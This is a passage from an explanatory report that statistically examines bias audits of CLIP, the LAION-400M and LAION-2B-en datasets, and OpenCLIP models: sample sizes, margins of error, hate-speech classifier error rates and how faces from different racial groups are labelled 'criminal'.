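None of these figures includes obtaining the data. A developer that has just trained a model already has the training images stored, but outsiders have to download and store them, which can be a larger obstacle than running the forward passes. This is one reason Birhane and colleagues ask for public funding of computing power for independent auditors.

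People don't have time to look through datasets this large. In *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation of LAION-5B for the research project Knowing Machines, Buschek and Thorp calculate that it would take a person 781 years to look at every picture for one second each, working eight hours a day, five days a week. At the same pace, CLIP's 400 million pairs would take about 53 years, and 10,000 pictures would take less than three hours.

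A person can tell in one second that a picture shows a dog, but needs longer to decide whether a caption is hateful, or whether a photograph of a child in swimwear comes from a clothing shop or an exploitative source. At 30 seconds an item, one person could review 10,000 items in about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The 400 million pairs would take that person about 1,600 years of full-time work, and a thousand reviewers would need more than a year and a half. Even the richest company therefore has to take a sample when people must judge the items.

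The human time that labelling takes also explains why a developer would use an existing probe set like FairFace. Its makers needed at least 325,000 judgements to label 108,501 faces three times each. OpenAI used those labels without repeating the work, and could score CLIP's answers automatically.

### What 0.0025% measures

FairFace is a probe set, so the 0.0025% figure has no bearing on how precise the test was. If OpenAI had trained CLIP on only one million pairs, the same 10,000 faces would equal 1% of the training total, but the interval around the 4.9% rate would be just as wide. Birhane and colleagues repeated the test on 597 photographs of other faces, equal to 0.00015% of CLIP's 400 million training pairs.

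OpenAI's training dataset included a filtered part of YFCC100M, the collection that supplied most of FairFace, so CLIP may have been trained on some of the test photographs. The test results may therefore carry over less well to new faces. FairFace is still not a sample of the training data, because its makers deliberately changed the racial mix. They began with 7,125 faces drawn at random, identified the countries with too many white faces for their purposes, and later stopped collecting from the United States and Europe.

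OpenAI also used small datasets to test CLIP's accuracy. It measured accuracy on more than 30 datasets, and Radford and colleagues note that the validation sets they used to guide development often have thousands of examples, a tiny number compared with 400 million. If the bias check is unreliable because it used so much less data than training did, then so are the accuracy scores that made CLIP famous, yet hardly anyone objects to those on grounds of size. The larger imbalance is that OpenAI ran many more tests for accuracy than for bias and used the accuracy tests to guide development.

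Another passage of the CLIP paper supports the complaint better than the percentage does. Radford and colleagues used a duplicate detector to compare the pictures in 35 test datasets with the training examples, because any overlap could have inflated CLIP's scores. They found a median overlap of 2.2% and concluded that it had made almost no difference, though they could not tell how many copies the detector had missed among the 400 million examples. OpenAI was evidently able to search its training data by machine when the reliability of its accuracy scores was at stake. Radford and colleagues report no similar search for demeaning captions, although they acknowledge that the pairs are "unfiltered and uncurated" and that CLIP learned social biases from them. It is unknown whether anyone at the company considered such a search.

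### How much 10,000 faces can show about each group

A sample of 10,000 faces is large enough to estimate the overall rate. Estimates for individual groups may be too imprecise, because the precision of each depends only on the number of faces in that group.

In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) counted 10,954 photographs in FairFace's test portion, with groups ranging in size from 396 Middle Eastern women to 1,122 white men. Radford and colleagues describe their own selection only as 10,000 images from FairFace, but it probably had a similar make-up. If so, it contained about 1,420 Black faces. For a rate of 14.4%, the usual formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of 12.6% to 16.2%, very close to the one they published.

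If 10,000 faces were split evenly into fourteen groups by race and gender, each group would have about 714. If half the faces in a group had some property, the 95% margin of error would be 3.7 percentage points. For Middle Eastern women, with about 360 faces, it would be 5.2 points.

A bias test has to compare groups, which is harder than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. For two groups of n faces each, with rates that average p, the smallest gap that a test will reliably detect is about

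d = 2.8 × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

"Reliably" means detecting a real gap four times in five, using a test that finds a gap one time in twenty when there is none. Those two choices give the factor 2.8. With p at 5% and n at 714, the gap has to be about 3.2 points to be detected reliably. If CLIP had given offensive labels to 3.4% of one group and 6.6% of another, nearly twice the rate, a test of this size would still have missed the difference one time in five, and it would miss smaller gaps more often.

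| Division of the 10,000 faces | Groups | Average faces per group | 95% margin at a rate of 50% | Smallest gap reliably detected near a rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Race | 7 | 1,429 | ±2.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Race and gender | 14 | 714 | ±3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Race, gender and three age groups | 42 | 238 | ±6.4 points | 5.6 points |
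| Race, gender and nine age groups | 126 | 79 | ±11 points | 9.7 points |

The main gaps found in 2021 are well above their margins of error. Black faces got non-human labels 6.8 percentage points more often than Indian faces, the next highest group, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The gap between men and women in crime-related labels was 6.7 points, with a margin of about 1.3. The half-point gap between white and Indian faces in crime-related labels could easily be due to chance.

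Comparing many groups can also produce false alarms. Fourteen groups make 91 pairs, so even if CLIP treated every group alike, a test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate would flag four or five pairs on average. To guard against this, a researcher can require stronger evidence from each pair. The simplest correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by 91, which raises the smallest reliable gap from 3.2 points to about 5.

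Radford and colleagues reported the rates of offensive labels by race, gender and age separately, but not for the fourteen groups that combine race and gender. They broke down results by race and gender together only for a milder question, whether CLIP could tell men from women. Zero-shot accuracy on that question ranged from 95.3% for white women to 98.3% for Indian women and Middle Eastern men. This three-point gap is close to the smallest that can be detected with groups of this size.

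Breaking the results down further by age would have been most useful. Non-human labels fell mostly on Black people and on the young, so the rate for Black children may have been much higher than the rate for either group, or the two patterns may have been largely unrelated. Readers can't tell which from the published tables. But adding all nine age groups would leave an average of 79 faces per group, so a test could reliably distinguish two rates near 5% only if one were close to zero and the other close to 10%.

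Many groups would be smaller than that average. FairFace is more balanced by race than by age, and *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) found it still uneven after merging the nine age groups into five. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how models depict doctors and therapists, merged the nine into three. Merging gives each group more faces, but it can hide differences between ages. The 2025 audit put everyone under 20 in one group, whereas OpenAI's "child" label had a far larger effect at ages 3 to 9 than at 10 to 19.

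A rate of zero is also weaker evidence when the group is small. If none of n faces gets an offensive label, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. None of the roughly 1,400 East Asian faces got a non-human label, which puts that limit at 0.2% and makes the finding reliable. For a group of 79, the limit would be nearly 4%. Radford and colleagues also report a 0% rate of crime-related labels for people over 70, but a combined rate of 10.4% for crime-related and non-human labels in the same group. Either all the wrong labels in that group were non-human ones, or one of the figures is a mistake.

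Kärkkäinen and Joo planned categories for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders but dropped them after finding very few examples, so the audit has no sample of either group, whatever its total size. Errors in the race labels are less obvious, and they usually make groups look more alike than they are. If a tenth of the faces labelled Black belonged to a group whose rate was 5%, the 14.4% in OpenAI's table would correspond to a true rate of about 15.4%.

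OpenAI could have reduced the sampling error by testing the zero-shot version of CLIP on all of FairFace's labelled faces. Krishnan and colleagues count 97,698 in the training and test portions together, and running the model on all of them would have taken one V100 about eleven minutes. OpenAI also tested a second version, with a classifier fitted to FairFace's labels, and only that version would have had to exclude the faces used for fitting. Using all the faces for the zero-shot version would have shrunk the average margin for the fourteen groups from 3.7 points to 1.2. Even if each group had been divided into nine age groups, the resulting 126 groups would have averaged about 775 faces each, slightly more than the fourteen did in the original test.

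## LAION-400M and LAION-2B: measuring hateful text from 16 million captions

Birhane and colleagues, who criticised OpenAI for testing CLIP on so few faces, also used samples when they audited LAION's captions to find out whether the larger LAION-2B-en has a higher share of hateful text than LAION-400M. With 16 million captions, they could measure a difference of less than 0.05 percentage points. The classifier used to identify hateful captions is the weaker part of the audit, because it was trained on tweets and they had no error rates for it on captions.

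### How the audit worked

LAION publishes LAION-400M as 32 files, or shards, and LAION-2B-en as 128. Birhane and colleagues drew 100,000 captions at random from each file, which gave them 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. These samples were about 0.8% and 0.6% of the datasets.

Birhane and colleagues ran every caption through pysentimiento, a free toolkit for analysing opinions in social media posts. Its hate-speech classifier returns three scores between 0 and 1, which estimate how likely a text is to be hateful, targeted or aggressive. The researchers describe targeted text as aimed at a specific group, such as women or immigrants, but the model's documentation, pysentimiento's *Hate Speech detection in English*, defines it as aimed at a specific individual.

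Their measure, the Hate Content Rate (HCR), is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold P:

HCR(P) = 100 × (captions with a score above P) / (captions scored)

Each of the three scores has its own rate. A combined rate counts a caption once if any of its scores is above P. With P at 0.5, the combined results were:

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions scored | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
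| Captions flagged (approximate) | 9,500 | 44,000 |
| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |

A lower threshold flags more captions. At the lowest thresholds that Birhane and colleagues plotted, the rate for the hateful score alone reached about 0.6% in LAION-400M and 0.7% in LAION-2B-en. The larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold, so the choice of 0.5 doesn't determine which dataset has the higher rate.

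### Where the 12% comes from

According to the paper's abstract, hateful content increased by nearly 12%. This is the relative increase between two rates that are both below 0.4%. The Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was a senior fellow, announced that such content appeared at "a significantly higher rate — nearly 12% — in the larger dataset", which a hurried reader could take to mean that 12% of the captions are hateful.

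To calculate it, Birhane and colleagues compared the lower end of the interval for LAION-2B-en with the upper end for LAION-400M:

(0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 = 12.2%

The paper's figure is 12.26%, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded rates. This comparison is deliberately cautious, since it assumes that sampling error made the lower rate too low and the higher rate too high, each by its full margin. The best single estimate of the increase comes from the ratio of the rates themselves, 0.344 / 0.298 = 1.154, or about 15%. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a ratio gives a 95% interval of 13% to 18%.

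The classifier flagged 46 more captions per 100,000 in the larger dataset, with a margin of error of about 7. That difference might not matter to someone choosing between the datasets, but across 2.32 billion pairs it adds up to about 1.07 million captions.

The samples were far larger than this comparison required. By the formula used above to compare groups of faces, about 240,000 captions from each dataset would be enough to detect a gap of this size 80% of the time. Birhane and colleagues sampled more than 13 times that many even from the smaller dataset.

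### Why they didn't score every caption

Birhane and colleagues sampled because their computing power was limited. The 6.2 terabytes they cite for downloading LAION-2B-en must include the images. The June version of their paper lists the files with the captions and web addresses at 54 gigabytes for LAION-400M and 321 gigabytes for LAION-2B-en, small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive. Storage was therefore a much smaller obstacle to auditing the text than to auditing the images.

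Running the classifier was the larger task. Classifying both datasets in full would have taken about 170 times as much computation as classifying the sample. Better-equipped teams can classify a full dataset, as the CommonPool team did with its own.

Checking every caption would have removed margins of error of 0.006 and 0.003 percentage points, and the estimated increase would almost certainly have stayed between 13% and 18%. The main benefit would have been a full list of flagged captions, about 8 million in LAION-2B-en, for anyone who wanted to remove or study them.

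### Whether the sample was reliable within each dataset

Birhane and colleagues' warning about confidence intervals concerns the links between websites in Common Crawl. The version of Common Crawl they cite has 384 million hosts joined by 2.47 billion links. Research on networks shows that summary figures from a sample can differ greatly from those for the whole network.

Sampling a network by following its links is seriously flawed because well-connected sites come up too often. Birhane and colleagues instead drew rows from a finished list. They also published the range of rates across the files, so readers can check whether the draw behaved as random sampling theory predicts.

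Suppose all 32 files of LAION-400M have the same true rate. The rates measured in samples of 100,000 captions should then differ only through sampling error, with a standard deviation of

√( 0.00298 × 0.99702 / 100,000 ) = 0.00017, or 0.017 percentage points

The lowest and highest of 32 samples typically fall about two standard deviations from the average, and those of 128 samples typically fall about 2.6 away. The observed ranges that Birhane and colleagues report for the hateful score closely match the predictions.

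| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 32 | 128 |
| Predicted standard deviation between files | 0.017 points | 0.019 points |
| Predicted lowest and highest rates | 0.26% and 0.33% | 0.30% and 0.39% |
| Observed lowest and highest rates | 0.26% and 0.33% | 0.30% and 0.38% |

The spread would have been wider if each file had come from a different part of the web. For example, if the files' true rates had varied with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, the lowest and highest of the 32 rates would have been near 0.23% and 0.37%.

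The Cohen's d of 2.64 that Birhane and colleagues report for the hateful score also supports this. Cohen's d is the gap between the two datasets divided by the typical spread between files, so a gap of 0.046 points means the spread is about 0.0174. Random draws from identical files would give a spread of 0.0183, and the difference between the two spreads could easily be due to chance.

The links between websites did not visibly worsen the estimate for either dataset. LAION had evidently mixed the pairs well before splitting them into files, so an auditor with time for only a few files could have taken more captions from each with little loss of accuracy. Doing the same in a dataset split by website or by date would risk a misleading estimate.

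The files also show that a smaller audit could have ranked the two datasets wrongly. The average is clearly higher for LAION-2B-en, but the two ranges overlap. An auditor who compared 100,000 captions from each dataset would have found a higher rate in LAION-400M about 3% of the time.

LAION-2B-en contains many duplicated image-caption pairs, and the Hate Content Rate counts every copy. That is reasonable for an audit of training data, since a model trains on every copy too. But the rate doesn't measure how many different hateful captions there are or how many people wrote them.

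### Why extrapolation failed

The warning about web data rests mainly on a calculation in which Birhane and colleagues used LAION-400M to predict the number of flagged captions in LAION-2B-en. They multiplied the upper end of the smaller dataset's interval, 0.304%, by 2.32 billion, which gives about 7.1 million. Their sample from LAION-2B-en gave a lower bound of 7.9 million. The prediction was 0.865 million captions below that bound, even though they had chosen the figures most favourable to it.

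Their upper bound of 8.6 million for LAION-2B-en doesn't follow from their interval. Multiplying 0.347% by 2.32 billion gives 8.05 million, and a total of 8.6 million would need a rate of 0.371%. The mistake makes the estimate look about five times as uncertain as it was, but it doesn't affect the shortfall, which depends on the lower bound.

The prediction failed because the two datasets are different populations, and an interval computed from LAION-400M describes only that dataset. If Birhane and colleagues had scored all 413 million of its captions, with no sampling error, they would still have predicted about 6.9 million for LAION-2B-en instead of 8 million. They are right that auditors shouldn't apply one web dataset's rate to another, but not because captions depend on one another.

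Size alone can't explain the higher rate, which limits what the audit can show about scale. If 400 million pairs were drawn at random from LAION-2B-en, their Hate Content Rate would be about 0.344%, the same as the whole dataset's. The way LAION selected the pairs must have changed. One change was the looser CLIP cut-off, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that the larger collection also drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl.

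In practice, size and selection are hard to separate. A developer who wants nearly six times as many pairs from the same source may have to accept worse ones, so the larger target could have caused the higher rate. However, the audit compares only two datasets. The p-value for the hateful score, about 2 in 100 billion billion, is strong evidence that these two differ, but not that the next larger dataset will be worse. To test that, an auditor would need several datasets of different sizes built with the same rules, not more captions from these two.

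### A classifier trained on tweets

The English classifier was trained on tweets from HatEval, a contest that Basile, Bosco and colleagues ran on detecting hate speech against women and immigrants (*SemEval-2019 Task 5*, 2019). The contest had 13,000 English tweets, 10,000 of them for training and development. The organisers collected tweets by monitoring the accounts of likely victims, downloading the tweet histories of identified haters, and searching for words such as "refugee" and common insults for women. Crowd workers and two experts labelled each tweet.

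Only about 10% of the tweets the organisers labelled were hateful, so they raised the share to about 42% to give the competing systems enough examples. Hateful text is therefore far more common in this training data than among captions. The data also contains little hate directed at other groups, such as gay or disabled people, so a classifier trained on it may miss such hate.

Birhane and colleagues report the same rates, 0.298% and 0.344%, for captions with a hateful score above 0.5 and for captions with any of the three scores above 0.5. The rates for any score should be at least a little higher, and HatEval's labels probably explain why they aren't. HatEval's annotators marked a tweet as aggressive or aimed at an individual only if they had already marked it hateful. Pérez, Rajngewerc and colleagues (2021) call these labels hierarchical in *pysentimiento*. The classifier would therefore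 seldom give a high score for aggression or for targeting an individual without also giving a high hateful score.

The June version of the paper does print two such captions. A joke telling a man to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggressive and 0.401 for hateful, and a T-shirt slogan scored 0.559 for targeted and 0.395 for hateful. For both rates to round to 0.298%, the LAION-400M sample could contain no more than about 32 such captions among 3.2 million. That is possible, but Birhane and colleagues may instead have printed the hateful rate in both places. Under either explanation, the comparison between the datasets holds for the hateful score alone.

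Those two captions also look harmless, but the combined measure counts both as failures. Readers could reasonably disagree about other examples, such as a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants that scored 0.902 for hateful.

HatEval's results give more reason to worry about false alarms. The best of 69 English entries scored 0.651 on macro-averaged F1, where 1 is perfect. The top three systems all mislabeled the same 569 of 2,971 test tweets. Of those, 507 were harmless tweets flagged as hateful, about 29% of all the harmless tweets in the test. One of these harmless tweets was an affectionate remark about the writer's mother that contained an insult. *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (2020) reports a false-positive rate of about 65% for another classifier on the English test.

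*Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability* (2020) found that every training tweet with the hashtag "#buildthatwall" was labeled hateful, but only about 20% of the test tweets with that hashtag were. A system that learned the training labels perfectly would have misclassified many of the test tweets.

Pysentimiento may do better than these systems because it uses BERTweet, a newer model already trained on about 850 million English tweets. But mistakes may also be more common for some groups than others. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers trained on hate-speech datasets flagged tweets in African-American English more often. Pérez and colleagues tested Pysentimiento for bias only on recognising emotions in English, because they found no suitable dataset with demographic information for the other tasks.

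### Captions of unsafe pictures

In the sample from LAION-2B-en, Birhane and colleagues also compared the caption scores with LAION's own scores for unsafe images. Of the captions whose image scored 0.5 or more for unsafe content, 6.25% had a hateful score above 0.5, compared with 0.24% of the other captions. Image filters therefore find some of the same pairs as text filters, although the correlation between the two scores is only 0.227.

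These rates fit the overall figure of 0.344% if about 1.7% of the sampled pairs have unsafe pictures. In that case, removing all the unsafe pictures would still leave about two-thirds of the flagged captions. Birhane and colleagues found extremely toxic captions, some about sexual violence against women, beside inoffensive images. They recommend filtering pictures and text together. They also want dataset makers to publish the raw scores, so that someone building a model for children's stories can choose a stricter cut-off than someone generating stock photographs.

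The association suggests another possible reason for the gap between the datasets. If the same two rates hold in LAION-400M, a rise in the share of unsafe pictures from about 1% to 1.7% would produce the entire gap. Birhane and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison there, because LAION-400M has broad safety tags but no numerical scores. The Hate Content Rate also doesn't separate pornographic captions that are plainly misogynistic from those that may merely contain words the classifier learned from abusive tweets.

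### Correcting the rate for mistakes

An auditor who knows how often a classifier errs can correct the rate it produces. Let p be the true share of hateful captions and q the share the classifier flags. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of hateful captions it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless captions it flags. (Specificity, the share of harmless captions it correctly passes, is 1 − f.) The flagged captions are the hateful ones it catches plus the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

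q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The error rates from HatEval don't apply in this formula. If the classifier had flagged 29% of harmless captions, it would have flagged more than a quarter of all captions, because nearly all of them are harmless. It flagged about 0.3%, so its false-positive rate on captions can't be much higher than that. Such a low rate is plausible because most captions name a product or describe a scene and contain nothing that resembles abuse.

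Even a low false-positive rate can account for most of the flags. The audit flagged about 298 of every 100,000 captions in LAION-400M. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of hateful captions and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. It would produce the same result if about 123 of every 100,000 captions were hateful, because it would flag 98 of those and 200 of the 99,877 harmless ones. Two-thirds of the flags would then be wrong, and the true rate would be 0.123%, less than half the published 0.298%.

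The error rates in this table are illustrative, with sensitivity held at 80% throughout.

| False-positive rate, LAION-400M | False-positive rate, LAION-2B-en | Corrected rate, LAION-400M | Corrected rate, LAION-2B-en | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.373% | 0.430% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.248% | 0.305% | 23% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.123% | 0.180% | 47% |
| 0.2% | 0.246% | 0.123% | 0.123% | 0% |

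Sampling error is less than 0.01 percentage points in either direction for every corrected rate in the table. The assumption about false positives changes the rate for LAION-400M by 0.25 points, and scoring the other 99% of the captions would not reduce that uncertainty.

If the classifier's false-positive rate is the same in both datasets, correcting for it would raise the relative increase above the published 12% or 15%. But a false-positive rate only 0.046 percentage points higher in LAION-2B-en would account for the whole difference. That could well happen if, for example, the larger dataset has more crude but harmless captions.

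Low sensitivity would instead make the estimates too low. If the classifier caught only half the hateful captions and flagged nothing by mistake, the true rate in LAION-400M would be 0.596%, twice the published figure. The published rates could therefore be too high or too low, but the difference between the datasets in how often this classifier flags captions is well established.

Birhane and colleagues ask other researchers to repeat the comparison with different classifiers, such as Detoxify, HateSonar and the Perspective API. They published their data on all 16 million captions for this purpose. Running another classifier on the same captions would be a good test, because any disagreement would come from the classifiers and not from which captions were sampled.

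Agreement between classifiers would be less conclusive, since they can share mistakes, as HatEval's three best systems did. People could check the flags more directly by reading 1,000 flagged captions from each dataset without knowing which dataset each came from. At 30 seconds a caption, this would take one person about 17 hours and would estimate the share of correct flags in each dataset to within about three percentage points.

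## OpenCLIP: testing for racial bias with 597 photographs

After finding more hateful captions in the larger LAION dataset, Birhane and colleagues tested whether a model trained on it also labels people more offensively. They compared two models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that publishes models built like OpenAI's CLIP. Both use the ViT-L/14 design, with 428 million parameters, but one was trained on LAION-400M and the other on the larger LAION-2B-en. In a test on 597 photographs, the first model labelled 14.0% of the Black men "criminal", and the second labelled 77.4%.

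The 597 photographs are enough to show that these two models differ. Showing that more training data caused the difference would require comparing more models, and even a million photographs wouldn't make up for having only two.

### The photographs and the eight labels

The photographs come from the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits made for research. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt against a white background, and Birhane and colleagues used one neutral-expression picture of each person. The people photographed consented, were paid and chose their own race and gender from preset options, whereas strangers assigned those labels in FairFace, which OpenAI used for its own bias check.

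Birhane and colleagues reused the seven offensive labels from OpenAI's test, four non-human and three crime-related. They added "human being" and put each label into the phrase "A photo of a ...". A formula called softmax then converts a photograph's cosine similarities with the eight phrases, c, into scores that add up to 1:

score of label j = exp(100·c_j) / [ exp(100·c_1) + … + exp(100·c_8) ]

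The label with the highest score is the top label, and the published rates are based on top labels. Because of the factor of 100, small differences in similarity produce large differences in score. If "criminal" has a similarity of 0.256, "suspicious person" has 0.250 and the other labels are much lower, "criminal" scores 0.65 and "suspicious person" 0.35. The average score for "criminal" on Black men's faces was 0.22 with the smaller dataset and 0.65 with the larger.

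| | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 13 of 93 (14.0%) | 72 of 93 (77.4%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 8% to 23% | 68% to 85% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 22 of 104 (21.2%) | 43 of 104 (41.3%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 14% to 30% | 32% to 51% |
| All faces labelled "human being" | 111 of 597 (18.6%) | 56 of 597 (9.4%) |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 73.9% | 75.4% |

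The second model was 1.5 points better by the usual measure. But Birhane and colleagues copied the accuracy figures from earlier papers, and the 73.9% seems to come from a longer training run than the tested model's. Schuhmann and colleagues reported 73.0% for a run of the right length, so the real gain may be closer to 2.4 points.

### How much 93 faces can show

The two intervals for Black men are far apart. By the formula used above for comparing groups of faces, photographs of about ten Black men would have given an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 63 points. A test with 93 would often miss a gap smaller than about 15 points, but this gap was about four times that size.

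The evidence for Black women is weaker, since the two models' intervals almost touch. But both models labelled the same 104 photographs, so an auditor can count the photographs whose label changed. In the least favourable case, none of the 22 women the first model labelled "criminal" were among the 43 the second model labelled "criminal", so 43 photographs changed to that label and 22 changed from it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in 75. Any overlap between the two groups would make the evidence stronger.

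These calculations treat the 597 people as a random draw from similar people photographed in the same way, so other kinds of photographs could give different rates. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen and Knott (2024) used synthetic faces to vary one feature at a time and found that expression affects CLIP's judgements of people more than age does. Smiling portraits of the same 93 men might produce a different rate, and adding thousands more neutral portraits wouldn't reveal that difference.

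### Counting "suspicious person" as well

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper by mostly the same team, reports the change in every label for every group as a percentage. For the two ViT-L/14 models, these percentages convert to the following numbers of faces.

| Group | Faces | "Human being" | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
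| Black men | 93 | +1 | +59 | −60 |
| Latino men | 52 | +3 | +36 | −39 |
| White men | 93 | −2 | +50 | −48 |
| Asian men | 52 | +26 | +15 | −41 |
| Black women | 104 | −16 | +21 | −5 |
| Latina women | 56 | −23 | +20 | +3 |
| White women | 90 | −50 | +19 | +31 |
| Asian women | 57 | +6 | +4 | −10 |

Among Black men, nearly all of the rise in "criminal" labels was offset by a drop in "suspicious person". OpenAI's test had counted "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" together as crime-related labels. By that count, the larger dataset led to one fewer Black man's face being labeled as crime-related, while white women had the largest increase, with 50 more faces.

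The switch still matters, because "criminal" is a worse thing to call someone than "suspicious person", and anyone using the second model to search photographs for "criminal" would probably see more Black men in the results. But the headline result depends on counting the two labels separately. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this kind of fragility, writing that different labels, another word for "human being", a different phrase around the label or another model design would allow "trivially flipping the results to favor another narrative".

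The researchers nonetheless attribute the harm directly to the larger dataset, arguing that they made the most standard choice at every step. That is a fair defence against having picked a convenient test, but it doesn't show that other reasonable tests would give the same result. Showing that would require a sample of label sets and phrases, and this experiment used only one of each.

### What else differed between the two models

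The two models differ in other ways besides the number of training pairs. LAION used a looser similarity cut-off for the larger dataset, so it includes pairs whose captions match their pictures less closely. The first model was trained on its 400 million pairs 32 times, or about 13 billion pictures counting repeats, while the second was trained on 32 billion. The second model's training used batches of about 82,000 pairs. Birhane and colleagues could not find the batch size for the first, and they say that batch size may have influenced the results.

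Chance in training may also account for some of the 63-point gap. Developers start a model from random weights, and two runs on identical data produce different models. With only one run per dataset, nobody can tell how much of the gap would appear between two runs on the same dataset.

To estimate the effect of dataset size in general, an auditor would average the change over several pairs of models. If the pairs are a random selection, the standard error of that average is roughly

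SE = √( (V_pairs + V_faces / n) / m )

m is the number of model pairs and n is the number of faces. V_pairs is how much the true change varies from pair to pair, and V_faces is the variation between individual faces. Adding faces shrinks only the V_faces term, and V_pairs can't be estimated from a single pair.

### Fourteen models but three comparisons

The 2024 paper extends the test to 14 models, using the same photographs and labels. Several of these models are snapshots of one training run taken an epoch apart, so the 14 come from at most nine runs. Only three designs have at least one model trained on each dataset: ViT-L/14 and two smaller ones with about 150 million parameters, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. The last number in each name is the width in pixels of the squares the model divides a picture into.

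| Labelled "criminal", LAION-400M → LAION-2B-en | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5% → 79.6% | 89.0% → 49.5% | 12.4% → 77.4% |
| Latino men | 98.1% → 51.0% | 84.1% → 38.5% | 1.9% → 71.2% |
| White men | 89.2% → 33.3% | 62.6% → 26.9% | 8.1% → 61.3% |
| Asian men | 88.9% → 9.6% | 41.8% → 9.6% | 0.0% → 28.8% |
| Black women | 81.5% → 8.2% | 43.8% → 32.7% | 21.2% → 41.3% |
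| Latina women | 16.1% → 0.9% | 20.5% → 14.3% | 3.6% → 39.3% |
| White women | 9.4% → 0.6% | 12.8% → 21.1% | 2.2% → 23.3% |
| Asian women | 10.5% → 0.0% | 7.5% → 1.8% | 0.0% → 7.0% |

The rates for LAION-400M seem to be averages over several snapshots, which would explain why the rate for Black men is 12.4% here and 14.0% in the 2023 paper. The abstract says the probability of a "criminal" label rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the larger design, but these figures are percentage points. The rate for Black men rose about sixfold.

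The larger dataset raised the rate for all eight groups with ViT-L/14, but lowered it in 15 of 16 comparisons with the two smaller designs, often by a lot. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the effect of dataset size depends on model size. That may be right, but they tested only one large design and two small ones, and the designs also differ in the width of the squares they divide images into.

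For Black men, the three changes are −20, −40 and +65 points, an average of +2. Treating the three pairs as a random selection gives a 95% interval of −136 to +140 points for the average effect. No rate can change by more than 100 points, so the interval includes every possible value. The limited number of faces accounts for only about 1% of the variance between the three results. Even three changes in the same direction would have been weak evidence, because that would happen by chance one time in four.

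The racial ranking is much more consistent. In all six columns of rates, Black men have the highest rate among men and Black women the highest among women. Some of the gaps are small, but the pattern persists across changes in both design and dataset. The evidence from the photographs is therefore stronger for bias against Black people in these models than for larger datasets making that bias worse.

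### A second audit with different photographs

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 models trained on the same two LAION datasets. They used 10,954 faces from FairFace and 4,934 pictures from PATA, which shows people in settings such as offices and laboratories. The results for crime-related labels were quite different from those in the Chicago test.

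| Share of all pictures given a crime-related label | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, FairFace | 6% | 5% |
| ViT-L/14, FairFace | 3% | 3% |
| ViT-B/32, PATA | 8% | 7% |
| ViT-L/14, PATA | 8% | 7% |

In the Chicago photographs, the share of all faces that the ViT-L/14 models labelled "criminal" went from about 8% to 45%. The results probably differ from those for FairFace more because of the labels than because of the photographs. Almost all the FairFace faces got neither a crime-related nor a non-human label, so the FairFace list presumably included harmless labels that fitted better than "human being" did.

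Al Sahili and colleagues also measured how unevenly models assign labels to different groups. Their measure, Max Skew, is the largest relative gap in labelling rates between any two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group "criminal" and 8% of another, the skew is 0.5, because the first rate is 50% higher. They calculated it by gender and by race for crime-related labels and for two kinds of character judgement, communion (warmth towards others) and agency (drive and ability).

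Of the 24 skew values in the paper's results table, 14 rose with the larger dataset and 10 fell, which is about the split expected by chance. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that every measure of bias got worse. The racial skew in crime-related labels did rise for ViT-L/14 on both sets of photographs, from 2.76 to 4.02 on FairFace and from 2.18 to 4.64 on PATA. For ViT-B/32, it fell on FairFace and rose on PATA.

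This gives some support to the finding that the larger design became more biased. But a relative gap is unstable when the rates are low. FairFace's seven race groups have roughly 1,560 faces each in this test. If a model labels 50 faces in one group and 10 in another, the skew is 4.0. Labeling five more faces in the second group would lower the skew to 2.3.

The character judgements changed more than the crime-related labels, and not always in the same direction. On FairFace, the larger dataset raised the share of faces given a negative communion label from 16% to 42% for ViT-B/32, but lowered it from 20% to 17% for ViT-L/14. An auditor who tested only one design, or only one kind of label, could have concluded either that the larger dataset made negative labels more common or that it made them less common.

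### Studies with more models

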